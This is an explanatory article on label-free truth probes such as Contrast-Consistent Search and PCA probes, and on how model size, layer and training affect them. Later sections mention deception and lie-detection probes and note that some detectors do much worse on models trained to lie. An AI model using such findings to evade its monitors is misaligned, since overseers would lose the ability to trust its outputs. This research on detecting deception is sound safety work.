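# How model size, layer and training stage affect unsupervised truth probes

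## What does a label-free truth probe measure?

An unsupervised truth probe is a small classifier, trained without labelled examples, that uses a language model's internal activations to guess whether a statement is true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). Burns and colleagues worried that a model trained to imitate human text will pick up human mistakes, and that one trained on human ratings may produce answers that raters like but cannot check. Representing truth internally is still useful to such a model because it helps with many tasks. If a probe could find this representation without labels, it would also work on questions that no human can answer, which have no labels to train on.

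Researchers usually summarise a label-free truth probe with one accuracy figure. That figure reflects several properties of the model at once, and identifying them requires examining the method closely.

### Activations, layers and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, often thousands of numbers long. Nearly all current models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers, and each layer changes the vector by adding something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the update as

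$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the token's vector after layer $\ell$, called its *activation* or hidden state at that layer. The attention term brings in information from other tokens. The MLP term takes $h'_\ell$, the vector with the attention term added, and transforms the information already at this position. A large model has many layers to probe. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, has 80.

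*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced *linear probes* as a tool for studying these layers. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The weights define a direction in activation space, which is called a *truth direction* if true statements land towards one end and false statements towards the other.

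The probe is deliberately simple because a complicated one might work out the answer itself from other information. Barez and colleagues caution that even with a simple probe, high accuracy shows only that someone can decode the property from the activations. The model's later layers may never use that property, or the probe may have detected something else that correlates with it.

A truth probe can be applied to a *base model*, which has learned only to predict text, or to an *instruction-tuned model*, which is a base model trained further to follow instructions, using examples, human feedback or both. Instruction tuning acts directly on the model's outputs and does not necessarily change its activations to match. Studies of label-free methods use both kinds of model. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*,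 assume a pretrained model with no later training, whereas Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, compare T5-11B with its instruction-tuned version, T5-FLAN-XXL.

### Building a contrast pair

A *contrast pair* consists of two texts that contain the same question but end in different answers, and exactly one of the texts is true. In an example from the appendix of Burns and colleagues, the question is whether the sentiment of "I loved this movie." is positive or negative. The first text, $x^+$, ends with "positive", and the second, $x^-$, ends with "negative". The plus sign marks the first answer listed, whether or not it is correct. Any question with two mutually exclusive answers works. For example, "Are cats mammals?" gives a pair ending in "Yes" and "No".

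The next step is to run the model on both texts and record the activation of the last token at some chosen layer, giving $\phi(x^+)$ and $\phi(x^-)$. These two vectors differ for two reasons. One text ends in "positive" and the other in "negative", which is obvious and useless. One is true and the other is false, which is the part worth having. To get rid of the first difference, CCS subtracts each group's mean:

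$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-$$

where $\mu^+$ is the average activation over all texts with the first answer and $\mu^-$ the average over all texts with the second. (Implementations usually rescale the vectors too, which matters less.) Every text in the plus group carries the trace of the word "positive", so that trace sits in the mean and disappears. Truth survives if the first answer is right about half the time, because it then mostly averages out of $\mu^+$.

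This reasoning depends on balanced data. If the first answer were always right, the subtraction should remove truth along with the word. Canavan and colleagues tested this on grade-school maths problems with proposed solutions. As expected, probes trained only on correct solutions did much worse than probes trained on a balanced set. But the researchers were surprised to find that training only on incorrect solutions worked about as well as using the balanced set, or better.

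### The CCS loss, with numbers

CCS maps each centred activation to a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the text is true:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top \tilde\phi(x) + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The vector $\theta$ is the probe's direction and $b$ is a constant. An ordinary supervised probe would now adjust $\theta$ and $b$ to match the labels. CCS has none, so it minimises two quantities that need no labels. The *consistency loss* uses the fact that the probabilities of two opposite answers should add up to one:

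$$L_{\text{cons}} = \left[\,p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\,\right]^2$$

A probe could satisfy this by answering 0.5 to everything. The *confidence loss* makes that expensive:

$$L_{\text{conf}} = \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The full loss is the sum of the two, averaged over all pairs.

Suppose the weighted sum $\theta^\top \tilde\phi + b$ is 1.39 for the movie review's "positive" text and −0.85 for its "negative" one. The sigmoid turns these into probabilities of 0.80 and 0.30. They add up to 1.10 instead of 1, so the consistency loss is $(0.80 - 0.70)^2 = 0.01$. The confidence loss is the square of the smaller probability, $0.30^2 = 0.09$, so the pair's total loss is 0.10.

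To make a prediction, CCS averages its two estimates of the probability that the first answer is right, $\tilde p = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p(x^+) + (1 - p(x^-))\right]$. Here the average is $(0.80 + 0.70)/2 = 0.75$. The table compares this pair with other possible probe outputs.

| Probe's output | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | Averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
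| Leans to "positive" | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Rejects both answers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Sure of "positive" | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.98 |
| Sure of "negative" | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.02 |

The third row is why the confidence loss cannot stand alone in principle: a probe that rejects both answers drives it to zero.

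The original confidence loss is low when either output is near 0, but an output near 1 does not reduce it. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe forced to give the same output every time would therefore do best with 0.4. Their corrected version also includes $1 - p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$ in the minimum, which removes this bias toward low outputs.

In practice, the confidence loss contributes more to accuracy than the consistency loss. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes with only one of the two losses, using one middle layer of the 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2 and five datasets where full CCS does well. Average accuracy stayed between 81% and 100% with only the confidence loss, but fell to between 60% and 70% with only the consistency loss. The all-0.5 solution does not fully explain this drop, because blocking that solution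 by other means did not restore accuracy.

The proposed explanation is that a sigmoid only gets close to 0 or 1 when the weighted sum is large in magnitude. For a $\theta$ of fixed length, that happens along directions where the activations vary a lot. So the confidence loss, which looks like a technical patch, steers the probe towards high-variance directions. Consistency, the logical property the method is named after, contributes less than one would think.

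### The PCA probe

If variance matters that much, one could look for it directly. The *PCA probe*, which also comes from Burns and colleagues, takes the difference between the two centred activations of each pair,

$$d_i = \tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-),$$

and applies principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the directions in which data vary most. The first principal component is the unit vector $w$ that maximises $w^\top \mathrm{Cov}(d)\, w$. The probe then sorts questions by whether $w^\top d_i$ is above or below zero. It has no consistency loss and no random starting point.

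It looks cruder than CCS, but a decomposition from the research group EleutherAI shows how close the two are. Write $A$ and $B$ for the positions of $\tilde\phi(x^+)$ and $\tilde\phi(x^-)$ along $w$. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(A - B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B)$$

The first two terms are large when activations spread far apart along $w$, which is roughly what the confidence loss favours. The last term adds to the total when $A$ and $B$ move in opposite directions, a loose form of consistency in which a high score for one answer goes with a low score for the other.

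Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA probes agreed more often than two independent classifiers of the same accuracy would. In the original experiments, the two methods' average accuracies were about one point apart. Their accuracy seems to come mostly from the contrast pairs, which both methods use.

### Which end is "true"?

The last two rows of the table have identical losses and opposite answers. Every probe has such a counterpart, because reversing the signs of $\theta$ and $b$ turns each probability $p$ into $1 - p$ without changing the corrected loss. The original loss can change slightly in total (the pair 0.80 and 0.30 becomes 0.20 and 0.70, and its loss drops from 0.10 to 0.05), but only because that formula favours low probabilities, whichever answer is right. The PCA probe has the same problem, since $w$ and $-w$ have the same variance. Both methods sort the questions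 into two groups but don't determine which group has "positive" as the true answer.

In principle, it is possible to tell which of the probe's two groups is the true one without labels. If two statements land in opposite groups, one is true and one is false, so the sentence joining them with "and" must be false. Whichever group that sentence falls into is the false one. Burns and colleagues describe this method in an appendix but do not use it in their evaluations. They compute accuracy with each group in turn treated as the true one and report the higher figure. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) does the same for its CCS baseline.

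Others fix the sign with the AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. If two true statements score 0.9 and 0.6, and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in three of the four true–false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. Unlike accuracy, the AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so a probe that ranks every true statement above every false one gets a 1 even if all its scores lie above 0.5. Reversing the probe turns 0.75 into 0.25, and Canavan and colleagues keep the direction with the higher value.

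Researchers still use labels at the end to decide which of the probe's two outputs means "true". This small amount of supervision prevents the reported score from falling below chance, which makes weak probes look better than they are.

Even once the sign is settled, the CCS loss does not single out truth, as Farquhar and colleagues proved. Their proof works for any yes-or-no feature $h$ of the questions, such as whether a review mentions an actor. A probe that outputs $h$ for the first text of each pair and $1 - h$ for the second has a CCS loss of exactly zero, because its two outputs always add up to one and one of them is always zero. The theorem shows only that such a probe exists as a function. A linear probe on real activations may be unable to express it, or training may never arrive at it. Still, when CCS does settle on truth, something other than the logic of negation must make it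 do so.

### Salience

A label-free truth probe mostly measures *salience*, which is how much of the variation in a set of activations lies along a feature's direction, compared with other features. For a unit-length direction $w$ and activations with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, one simple measure of salience is the share of total variance along $w$, $w^\top \Sigma w / \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$. Label-free probes usually use the set of differences $d_i$, and the PCA probe by definition picks the most salient direction in that set.

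Schouten and Bloem found a clear case in which the second principal component, not the first, tracked truth. They classified correct and incorrect statements placing cities in countries, using one principal component at a time. At the token carrying the answer, the first component was 99% accurate. At the full stop that followed, the first component was 51% accurate, which is about chance, and the second was 97% accurate. Truth had a good linear direction at both tokens, but at the full stop another feature varied more, so a PCA probe picked out that feature instead. CCS typically reached 98% on the same full-stop activations. PCA and CCS therefore do not always fail together, and a failure of one is weak evidence that the information is missing.

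A direction's salience also doesn't necessarily reflect its importance to the model. Burns and colleagues note that a network could stretch a direction tenfold at one layer and shrink it again at the next without changing its behaviour. The stretch would still raise the direction's salience. They also use "salient" in a looser sense, for features that a probe can find from very little data, sometimes a single contrast pair.

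### Four things behind one accuracy figure

When a probe scores higher on one model than on another, at least four quantities may differ between the two.

The first is what the model knows. Here, "knows" refers to whatever in the model's weights makes its predictions about the world correct. Nobody has measured this directly, and Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a well-defined procedure for establishing it exists yet. For CCS to work, the model must be able to judge whether a statement is true and must also be judging it while processing the text. Burns and colleagues say it is unclear when both conditions hold.

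The next question is whether that knowledge is linearly readable. The usual measure is the *supervised ceiling*, the accuracy of a linear probe trained with true/false labels on the same activations. This measure is imperfect. A supervised probe may exploit something that only correlates with truth, and a low score does not prove that the information is absent, since it may be encoded nonlinearly. Papers also calculate the ceiling differently. Burns and colleagues score their supervised probe on held-out questions, while Farquhar and colleagues report accuracy on the training data, which tends to be higher.

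The third quantity is how much of the readable information a label-free method finds. The *recovery gap* is the supervised ceiling minus the label-free probe's accuracy, so it measures how much the method misses. Farquhar and colleagues found a wide gap when they tested T5-11B on classifying encyclopedia entries by topic. Every unsupervised method scored near chance, while the supervised probe solved the task. They suggest that the information was linearly encoded but not salient enough for the unsupervised methods to find. This is plausible, but the supervised probe was scored on its training set, so part of the gap could be due to overfitting.

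The last item is the model's own output, usually measured by *zero-shot accuracy*. Researchers give the model a question with no worked examples and count whichever answer it assigns the higher probability. Zero-shot accuracy can change while the probe's accuracy stays about the same. Burns and colleagues put a string of absurd questions and answers in front of the prompts for UnifiedQA, a question-answering model. Its zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Prefixes with correct answers had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the unusual input rather than from the absurd answers misleading the model.

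Their test of DeBERTa, a model trained to fill in blanks, more cleanly separates what CCS measures from what the model outputs. The test used product reviews in a format that made the model's outputs nearly meaningless. CCS still reached 93.7% accuracy, against 71.6% for a zero-shot method adapted to the model.

Supervised probes show a similar split. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public, so they could check which facts the models had seen. For rare facts, they report that the internal representations were 84% separable with a linear probe, while the models expressed the facts only 54% of the time. The first number comes from a classifier on hidden states and the second from multiple-choice questions, so the two can't be compared exactly. Still, the direction of the difference is hard to explain if a model's outputs reveal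 everything it has stored.

Suppose CCS scores 65% on one model and 75% on another. If the supervised ceiling rose from 80% to 90%, the recovery gap stayed at 15 points. The second model then has more truth-related information in readable form, but the label-free method is no better at finding it. If the ceiling was 80% for both models, the gap shrank from 15 points to 5. The second model then has no more readable information, but truth is easier to find without labels, possibly because it is more salient. Telling these cases apart requires a supervised probe on the same activations and held-out questions. Even a higher ceiling wouldn't show whether the second model knows more or represents the same knowledge more linearly.

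## Are label-free probes more accurate on larger models?

Label-free probes probably get more accurate as models grow, but few experiments test this directly. Most papers test these probes on a single model, or on several models that differ in much more than size. The best comparison within one model family covers three sizes and uses very simple statements. Studies of supervised probes cover more model sizes, but supervised probes can become more accurate without label-free methods getting better at finding truth.

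### The six models of 2022

The earliest results come from Burns and colleagues, who ran CCS on six models, all small by current standards. Their ten datasets covered sentiment, topic classification, whether one text implies another, story endings, yes-or-no questions and physical common sense. From each dataset they took 1,000 examples (500 from the smallest), with the two answers equally common. They trained on 60% of the examples and tested on the rest, averaging results over about nine wordings of each question. They used activations from the last token at the last layer.

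The supervised ceiling comes from logistic regression, a standard linear probe, trained on both activations of each pair. The table shows averages over all ten datasets, in percent, and the parameter count of the largest public version of each model.

| Model | Parameters | Architecture | CCS | PCA probe | Supervised ceiling | Recovery gap of CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.36 billion | Encoder | 62.1 | 65.7 | 79.8 | 17.7 |
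| DeBERTa | 1.5 billion | Encoder | 78.5 | 77.0 | 86.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | Decoder | 61.7 | 60.8 | 78.1 | 16.4 |
| T5 | 11 billion | Encoder–decoder | 71.5 | 68.3 | 84.6 | 13.1 |
| UnifiedQA | 11 billion | Encoder–decoder | 82.1 | 78.8 | 89.8 | 7.7 |
| T0 | 11 billion | Encoder–decoder | 77.6 | 65.3 | 90.5 | 12.9 |

An encoder processes a whole text at once, so each token's activation can depend on the words before and after it. A decoder, also called an autoregressive model, processes text from left to right and predicts the next token. An encoder–decoder uses one network to process the input and another to generate the output.

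CCS accuracy doesn't rise consistently with model size in the table, so size isn't the main influence on it. CCS is 16.8 points less accurate on GPT-J than on DeBERTa, which has a quarter as many parameters. UnifiedQA and T0 are versions of T5 with further training, so all three have the same size and nearly the same architecture, yet CCS accuracy on them differs by up to 10.6 points. Chance can't explain differences this large, since Burns and colleagues put the standard error of such averages at no more than about 0.8 points.

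The models also differ in their training data. RoBERTa and DeBERTa had extra training on a dataset about whether one sentence implies another, which they needed for the zero-shot baseline. T0's training data included nine of the ten test datasets, including some of the test examples, so Burns and colleagues leave it out of their averages. UnifiedQA's training data included one of the ten. The activations come from the encoder for T5 and UnifiedQA but from the decoder for T0, because CCS generally reached a lower loss on those halves.

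The extra training may have made little difference for DeBERTa, at least on product reviews. CCS was about as accurate there with the training as without it, although the two tests used different prompts.

The closest comparison of model size in the table is between RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Both are encoders with the same extra training, and DeBERTa is about four times larger. CCS accuracy is 16.4 points higher on DeBERTa but the ceiling is only 6.3 points higher, so the recovery gap shrinks by 10 points. This is what we would expect if truth were easier to find without labels in larger models. But DeBERTa also uses a different attention mechanism, and comparing two models can't separate the effect of attention from the effect of size.

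The recovery gap is more closely related to the ceiling than to model size. GPT-J and RoBERTa have the lowest ceilings and the widest gaps, while DeBERTa and UnifiedQA have high ceilings and narrow gaps. One explanation is that when true and false statements lie far apart in a model's activations, they are easier to separate with or without labels.

T0 is an exception to the pattern, with the highest ceiling and a recovery gap of 12.9 points. Much of that gap seems to come from how CCS was trained. When Burns and colleagues trained one CCS probe on all ten datasets together, accuracy on T0 rose from 77.6% to 84.8%, reducing the gap to 5.7 points, while the average over the other five models barely changed. With the PCA probe, T0's gap is 25.2 points. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on the label-free method and its training data, even for the same model.

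### Left-to-right models

GPT-J's result deserves more attention than the others because GPT-J is autoregressive, like most large language models today. It has the lowest CCS accuracy in the table and also the lowest zero-shot accuracy, which was 56.0% even after Burns and colleagues adjusted the threshold so that both answers came up equally often.

CCS is 9.8 points less accurate on GPT-J than on T5. A supervised probe on the same activations is also 6.5 points less accurate on GPT-J, so about two-thirds of the shortfall isn't due to the lack of labels. The other 3.3 points come from a wider gap between CCS and the supervised probe.

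The left-to-right reading order doesn't quite work as an explanation, because by the last token a decoder has processed the whole question and the proposed answer. The choice of layer may matter more. At the last layer, an autoregressive model is about to predict the next token, and whether the previous answer was correct may not help much with that. Burns and colleagues found that middle layers worked better than the last layer for T5 and UnifiedQA, so the figures in the table probably understate the accuracy CCS can reach on some models.

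Marks and Tegmark (2023) also note in *The Geometry of Truth* that CCS probes fail to generalise in basic ways, especially on autoregressive models. They suggest that the probes may have found features that merely correlate with truth in the training data.

*Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, 2023) investigated why CCS performed poorly on autoregressive models and raised its accuracy on them, replicating earlier work by Belrose and Mallen. It also studied the effect of placing several worked examples before the question. The improved accuracy suggests that the GPT-J result reflects how the first experiments applied CCS more than a fixed limit of autoregressive models.

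Bashkansky and colleagues also compared CCS with a demanding baseline called *early exit*, which uses the model's own output stage to convert an intermediate layer's activations straight into an answer. If early exit does as well as CCS, the intermediate layers are useful, but CCS adds nothing to what the output stage can already extract from them.

### Three sizes of LLaMA 2

The clearest evidence on size comes from Marks and Tegmark, who tested probes on LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. All three models are autoregressive and belong to one family, so comparing them avoids most of the problems with the 2022 comparison.

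Their contrast pairs are statements instead of answered questions. One set pairs "The city of Paris is in France" with "The city of Paris is not in France". The other pairs "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" with the same sentence using "smaller". They took the activation at the full stop. To pick the layer, they swapped activations between true and false statements and watched how the model's answer changed. They picked layer 15 for the 13-billion-parameter model.

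They trained CCS on these pairs and compared it with two supervised probes. One was logistic regression. The other, which they call a *mass-mean probe*, simply uses the direction from the average false statement to the average true one:

$$\theta_{\text{mm}} = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

Most of the test measured transfer, which is how well a probe does on a dataset other than the one it was trained on. For example, a probe trained on cities was tested on Spanish–English translations, claims about companies, and sentences joining two facts with "and" or "or". This is harder than the main test of Burns and colleagues, which took its training and test questions from the same dataset.

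CCS, logistic regression and mass-mean probes all transferred better on larger models. When trained on the number comparisons, all three scored above 95% on the Spanish translations on the two larger models. The mass-mean probe did worse than the other two on the 7-billion-parameter model but roughly matched them on the larger ones. CCS was about as accurate as logistic regression across model sizes, despite being trained without labels.

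That is a much better result for CCS than the 16-point gap on GPT-J, but the two comparisons measure different things. In the transfer test, logistic regression was also trained on another topic, so its accuracy is not an upper bound. The statements in each dataset are also unusually uniform. They follow a fixed template and vary little except in subject and truth, so there are few other features for CCS to pick up. Subtracting the group means also removes much of the difference between "is" and "is not".

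One advantage of the simple statements, though, is that Marks and Tegmark chose facts the models very likely knew. If even the smallest model knows most of them, extra knowledge alone can't easily explain why probes transfer better on the larger ones. The larger models would have to represent truth more similarly across topics. In a comment on *How Well Do Truth Probes Generalise?*, one of the two researchers suggested that probes on small models may rely on surface features of the text, which would produce good scores on the training topic and poor scores elsewhere.

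This is still only three models from one family, and the facts are ones that nobody needs a probe to check.

### Llama 3.1 on harder tasks

Canavan and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with Llama 3.1 70B on one task, distinguishing safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. On the smaller model, CCS reached an AUROC of 0.75 when half of its training examples were safe. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, which is closer to the data a real monitoring system would receive, no label-free method exceeded 0.75 on either model.

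Over the same increase in model size, one supervised probe's AUROC on the commands rose from 0.67 on the 8B model to 0.87 on the 70B model. The probe was trained on labelled statements of the form "x is larger than y" and was applied to the commands unchanged. The larger model evidently had a direction that worked for both number comparisons and malicious commands, but the label-free methods failed to find anything as good in the skewed data. The comparison is a little unfair to them because the supervised probe didn't have to learn from that data.

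*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports less favorable results for CCS, which it used as a baseline for a new method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). ICM is also label-free, but instead of training a probe, it searches for a set of labels that the model can easily predict from one another and that don't contradict each other. It then uses those labels to prompt or fine-tune the model.

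The three main tasks were judging solutions to grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), judging answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses (Alpaca). The main experiments used Llama 3.1 base models, the 8B for GSM8K and the 70B for the other two tasks. CCS presumably ran on the same models, but the appendix with its results does not name any.

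| Task | Model in the main experiments | CCS | ICM | Fine-tuning on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 3.1 70B | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | Llama 3.1 70B | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The labels in the last column are correct answers for the first two tasks. For Alpaca they are ordinary human judgements, which can be wrong, so ICM could beat them.

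CCS does best on the task that used the smallest model, but the tasks differ, so this isn't evidence that larger models are worse for CCS. Even with a 70-billion-parameter model, CCS is unreliable on tasks more complicated than placing cities in countries.

The CCS scores are also inflated, because they use the layer and sign that gave the highest accuracy, and finding those takes labels. On Alpaca's 933 test comparisons, random guessing has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so at any one layer it would score at least 3 points away from 50% about 7% of the time. With the better sign at the best of dozens of layers, a score of 53% is about what guessing would produce.

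The TruthfulQA result is more informative. ICM reached 90.9% without labels, 28 points above CCS. The model could therefore distinguish most correct answers from incorrect ones, but CCS captured little of that distinction. The difference in accuracy isn't a recovery gap, because ICM can change or prompt the whole model, whereas CCS has to find one direction in fixed activations.

ICM improves with model size. On TruthfulQA, it was moderately less accurate than training on correct labels with the 8B model, and about as accurate with the 70B model. The same paper used ICM to train reward models, which score a chatbot's responses, from Claude 3.5 Haiku and the more capable Claude 4 Sonnet. With 512 training examples, average accuracy was 63% for Haiku and 74% for Sonnet. With about 5,000, it was 69% and 79%. So at least one label-free method is more accurate with stronger models, but it uses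 the model's predictions rather than a linear probe.

The evidence on label-free probes within a single model family covers only three sizes of LLaMA 2, tested on simple statements, and two sizes of Llama 3.1, tested on computer commands. No study seems to have tested label-free probes across a dozen or more models, which is surprising because CCS takes little compute to train once the activations are available.

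### The supervised trend

Nordby, Pais and Parrack (2026) did run such a sweep for supervised probes, using 12 models with 0.5 to 176 billion parameters. AUROC rose by about 5% for each tenfold increase in parameters ($R = 0.81$).

The phrase "5% AUROC" could mean 5 points (0.05) or a 5% relative increase, but the two readings give similar results over the range of model sizes tested. The largest model has 352 times as many parameters as the smallest, or about 2.5 tenfold increases. If the smallest model scored 0.80, the trend would put the largest at about 0.93 under the first reading and 0.91 under the second.

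A correlation of 0.81 means that model size, on a logarithmic scale, accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in probe accuracy between models ($0.81^2 \approx 0.66$). The remaining third is large enough for a probe to be more accurate on a small model than on one several times its size. The correlation may also be due to other things that tend to increase with size, such as the amount of training data.

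Other studies found similar trends in lie detection, which is related to judging whether a statement is true but is a different task. *Did You Lie?* tested four lie detectors on 31 openly available models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Two detectors were trained probes on activations, one used the model's written reasoning, and one used its output probabilities. When a prompt told the models to lie, all four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. Capability was measured by a general score, not by parameter count. The two activation probes and the probability-based detector did much worse on models trained to lie, so the trend doesn't carry over to every kind of deception.

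A supervised probe can also improve on its own dataset as models get larger, yet fail to transfer to other datasets. In *Cross Dataset Transfer Evaluation of Deception Probes*, the AUROC on held-out examples from the training dataset rose from 0.863 on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.908 at 3 billion and 0.936 at 8 billion. That is about 8 points per tenfold increase in parameters, steeper than the trend in Nordby, Pais and Parrack. But probes trained on one of three deception datasets and tested on another had an average AUROC of 0.468 over 30 tests on five models, slightly worse than chance.

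This looks like the opposite of what Marks and Tegmark found, possibly because the data differ. Their datasets contain only short factual claims, whereas deception datasets can vary in who is lying, about what and in what style.

Training data can reverse the apparent effect of model size. Kumar (2026) studied supervised deception probes on the Gemma 3 models and at first found that they did worse on the larger model. After he added text in a wider range of styles to the training data, detection was nearly perfect at both 4 and 27 billion parameters, so the inverse trend had come from narrow training data. An upward trend could have the same cause, and a study that uses only one training set cannot rule this out.

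### Width and overfitting

Larger models usually have wider activations, and this alone can make a probe look better. A linear probe on activations with $d$ numbers has $d$ weights and a constant. It can perfectly separate any $d + 1$ points that don't all lie on one hyperplane, even if their labels are random.

The three LLaMA 2 models have widths of 4,096, 5,120 and 8,192, all larger than the 1,980 statements in the number-comparison dataset. A supervised probe could therefore fit the dataset perfectly on any of the three models, even with random labels, so 100% training accuracy would not show whether the probe tracks truth.

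With more data, a difference in width alone can make probes look more accurate on larger models. When labels are random, the chance that a linear probe fits them perfectly drops from nearly one to nearly zero at around $2(d + 1)$ examples, which is about 8,200 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 16,400 for the 70-billion-parameter one. With 10,000 randomly labeled statements, a probe will almost certainly fit the labels perfectly on the larger model but not on the smaller one. The larger model would then seem to have a better truth direction, even though the labels had no connection with truth.

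Only held-out scores count when comparing model sizes. Burns and colleagues and Marks and Tegmark both used them. Farquhar and colleagues reported a ceiling for T5 that was scored on the training data. Such ceilings are harder to compare between models, because overfitting alone can give the wider model a higher ceiling and therefore a larger recovery gap.

Extra width gives label-free probes such as CCS more wrong solutions with a near-perfect loss. To bring its loss close to zero on $n$ pairs, CCS needs a large positive weighted sum of activations for one text in each pair and a large negative one for the other, which makes $2n$ conditions. When the number of activation dimensions $d$ is comfortably larger than $2n$, some direction will meet all of them for almost any choice of which answers to call true. With 600 pairs there are 1,200 conditions, and even the smallest LLaMA 2 model has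 more than three times that many dimensions. CCS tends to find directions along which the activations vary a lot, so its choice among these solutions isn't random, but this helps only if truth is one of those directions.

A size comparison also needs a realistic baseline. Because researchers usually report the better of a probe's two signs, even coin flips would average about 52% on 400 test questions. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports very high accuracy for linear probes with random weights, though CCS and supervised probes still did better. A random direction picks up a bit of every feature that varies, so if truth accounts for much of the difference between the two texts in a pair, many random directions will partly track it.

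If random probes also improve on larger models, some of the improvement in CCS comes from the activations rather than the method. Canavan and colleagues include a random probe among their baselines. The LLaMA 2 comparison has no random probe, so it can't show whether the advantage of CCS over a random direction grows with model size.

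## Does truth become a more prominent feature as models grow?

Probes transfer better on the larger LLaMA 2 models, possibly because truth is more salient in them. But accuracy is a poor measure of salience. In a simplified example with two features, a small change in salience can take a label-free probe from chance to perfect accuracy.

### Two competing features

Suppose the difference between the two activations of each contrast pair is

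$$d = a\,t\,u + b\,s\,v$$

Here $t$ is +1 if the first answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. The other feature, $s$, is also +1 or −1 but is independent of $t$, so the two match on half the pairs. For example, $s$ might indicate which answer has the more positive tone. The model represents $t$ along $u$ and $s$ along $v$, which are perpendicular unit vectors, and $a$ and $b$ set how strongly it represents each feature.

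The differences then have variance $a^2$ along $u$ and $b^2$ along $v$. The PCA probe picks the direction with the larger variance. A supervised probe can use $u$ in either case, because it learns from labels which direction matters. In the table, $b$ stays at 1.5 and $a$ increases.

| a | Variance along truth | Variance along the other feature | Truth's share of variance | PCA probe | Supervised probe |
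|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 2.25 | 31% | 50% | 100% |
| 1.4 | 1.96 | 2.25 | 47% | 50% | 100% |
| 1.6 | 2.56 | 2.25 | 53% | 100% | 100% |

The variance along truth nearly doubles between the first two rows, but the PCA probe doesn't improve. Between the last two, truth's share of the variance rises by only 6 points, yet the probe's accuracy jumps from 50% to 100%. If the rows were three sizes of a model, truth's salience would have risen smoothly and the information would have been fully readable at every size, but the PCA results would make it look as if truth had appeared suddenly in the largest one.

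Accuracy jumps when $a$ passes $b$, so it would never jump if the competing feature grew just as fast. Accuracy before the jump also depends on the competing feature. If $s$ matched $t$ on 70% of pairs, accuracy would jump from 70% to 100% at the same point. In a real model, noise and additional features would make the jump more gradual.

### What changes across the LLaMA 2 models

Marks and Tegmark looked for changes of this kind in LLaMA 2. Besides the city and number statements, their eight template datasets include Spanish translations, negated translations, and pairs of city statements joined with "and" or "or". They also used three messier datasets from earlier work, including one with about 32,000 factual claims.

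A twelfth dataset tests whether truth probes merely detect plausible text. It contains ordinary text, not true or false statements, and each text ends in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely one. Probes trained on it did worse than chance on some of the true/false datasets. This is because the likely ending of a negated statement can make it false, as "France" does after "The city of Paris is not in". For the 70-billion-parameter model, the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability the model assigns it is 0.85 on affirmative city statements and −0.63 on negated ones.

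Marks and Tegmark then applied PCA directly to the activations at the full stop, rather than to the differences within contrast pairs, as the PCA probe does. In the two larger models, true and false statements from most of the template datasets separated clearly along the top two components.

Model size made the most difference for the number comparisons. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the pooled "larger" and "smaller" statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". At 13 billion parameters, true and false statements separated within each dataset, but in opposite directions, so true "larger" statements fell on the same side as false "smaller" ones. At 70 billion, true and false statements separated along the same direction in both datasets.

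A model could produce the 13-billion-parameter pattern without representing truth. It would only have to represent whether the first number is bigger than the second. When it is, a "larger" statement is true and a "smaller" statement is false, so the two datasets would separate in exactly opposite directions.

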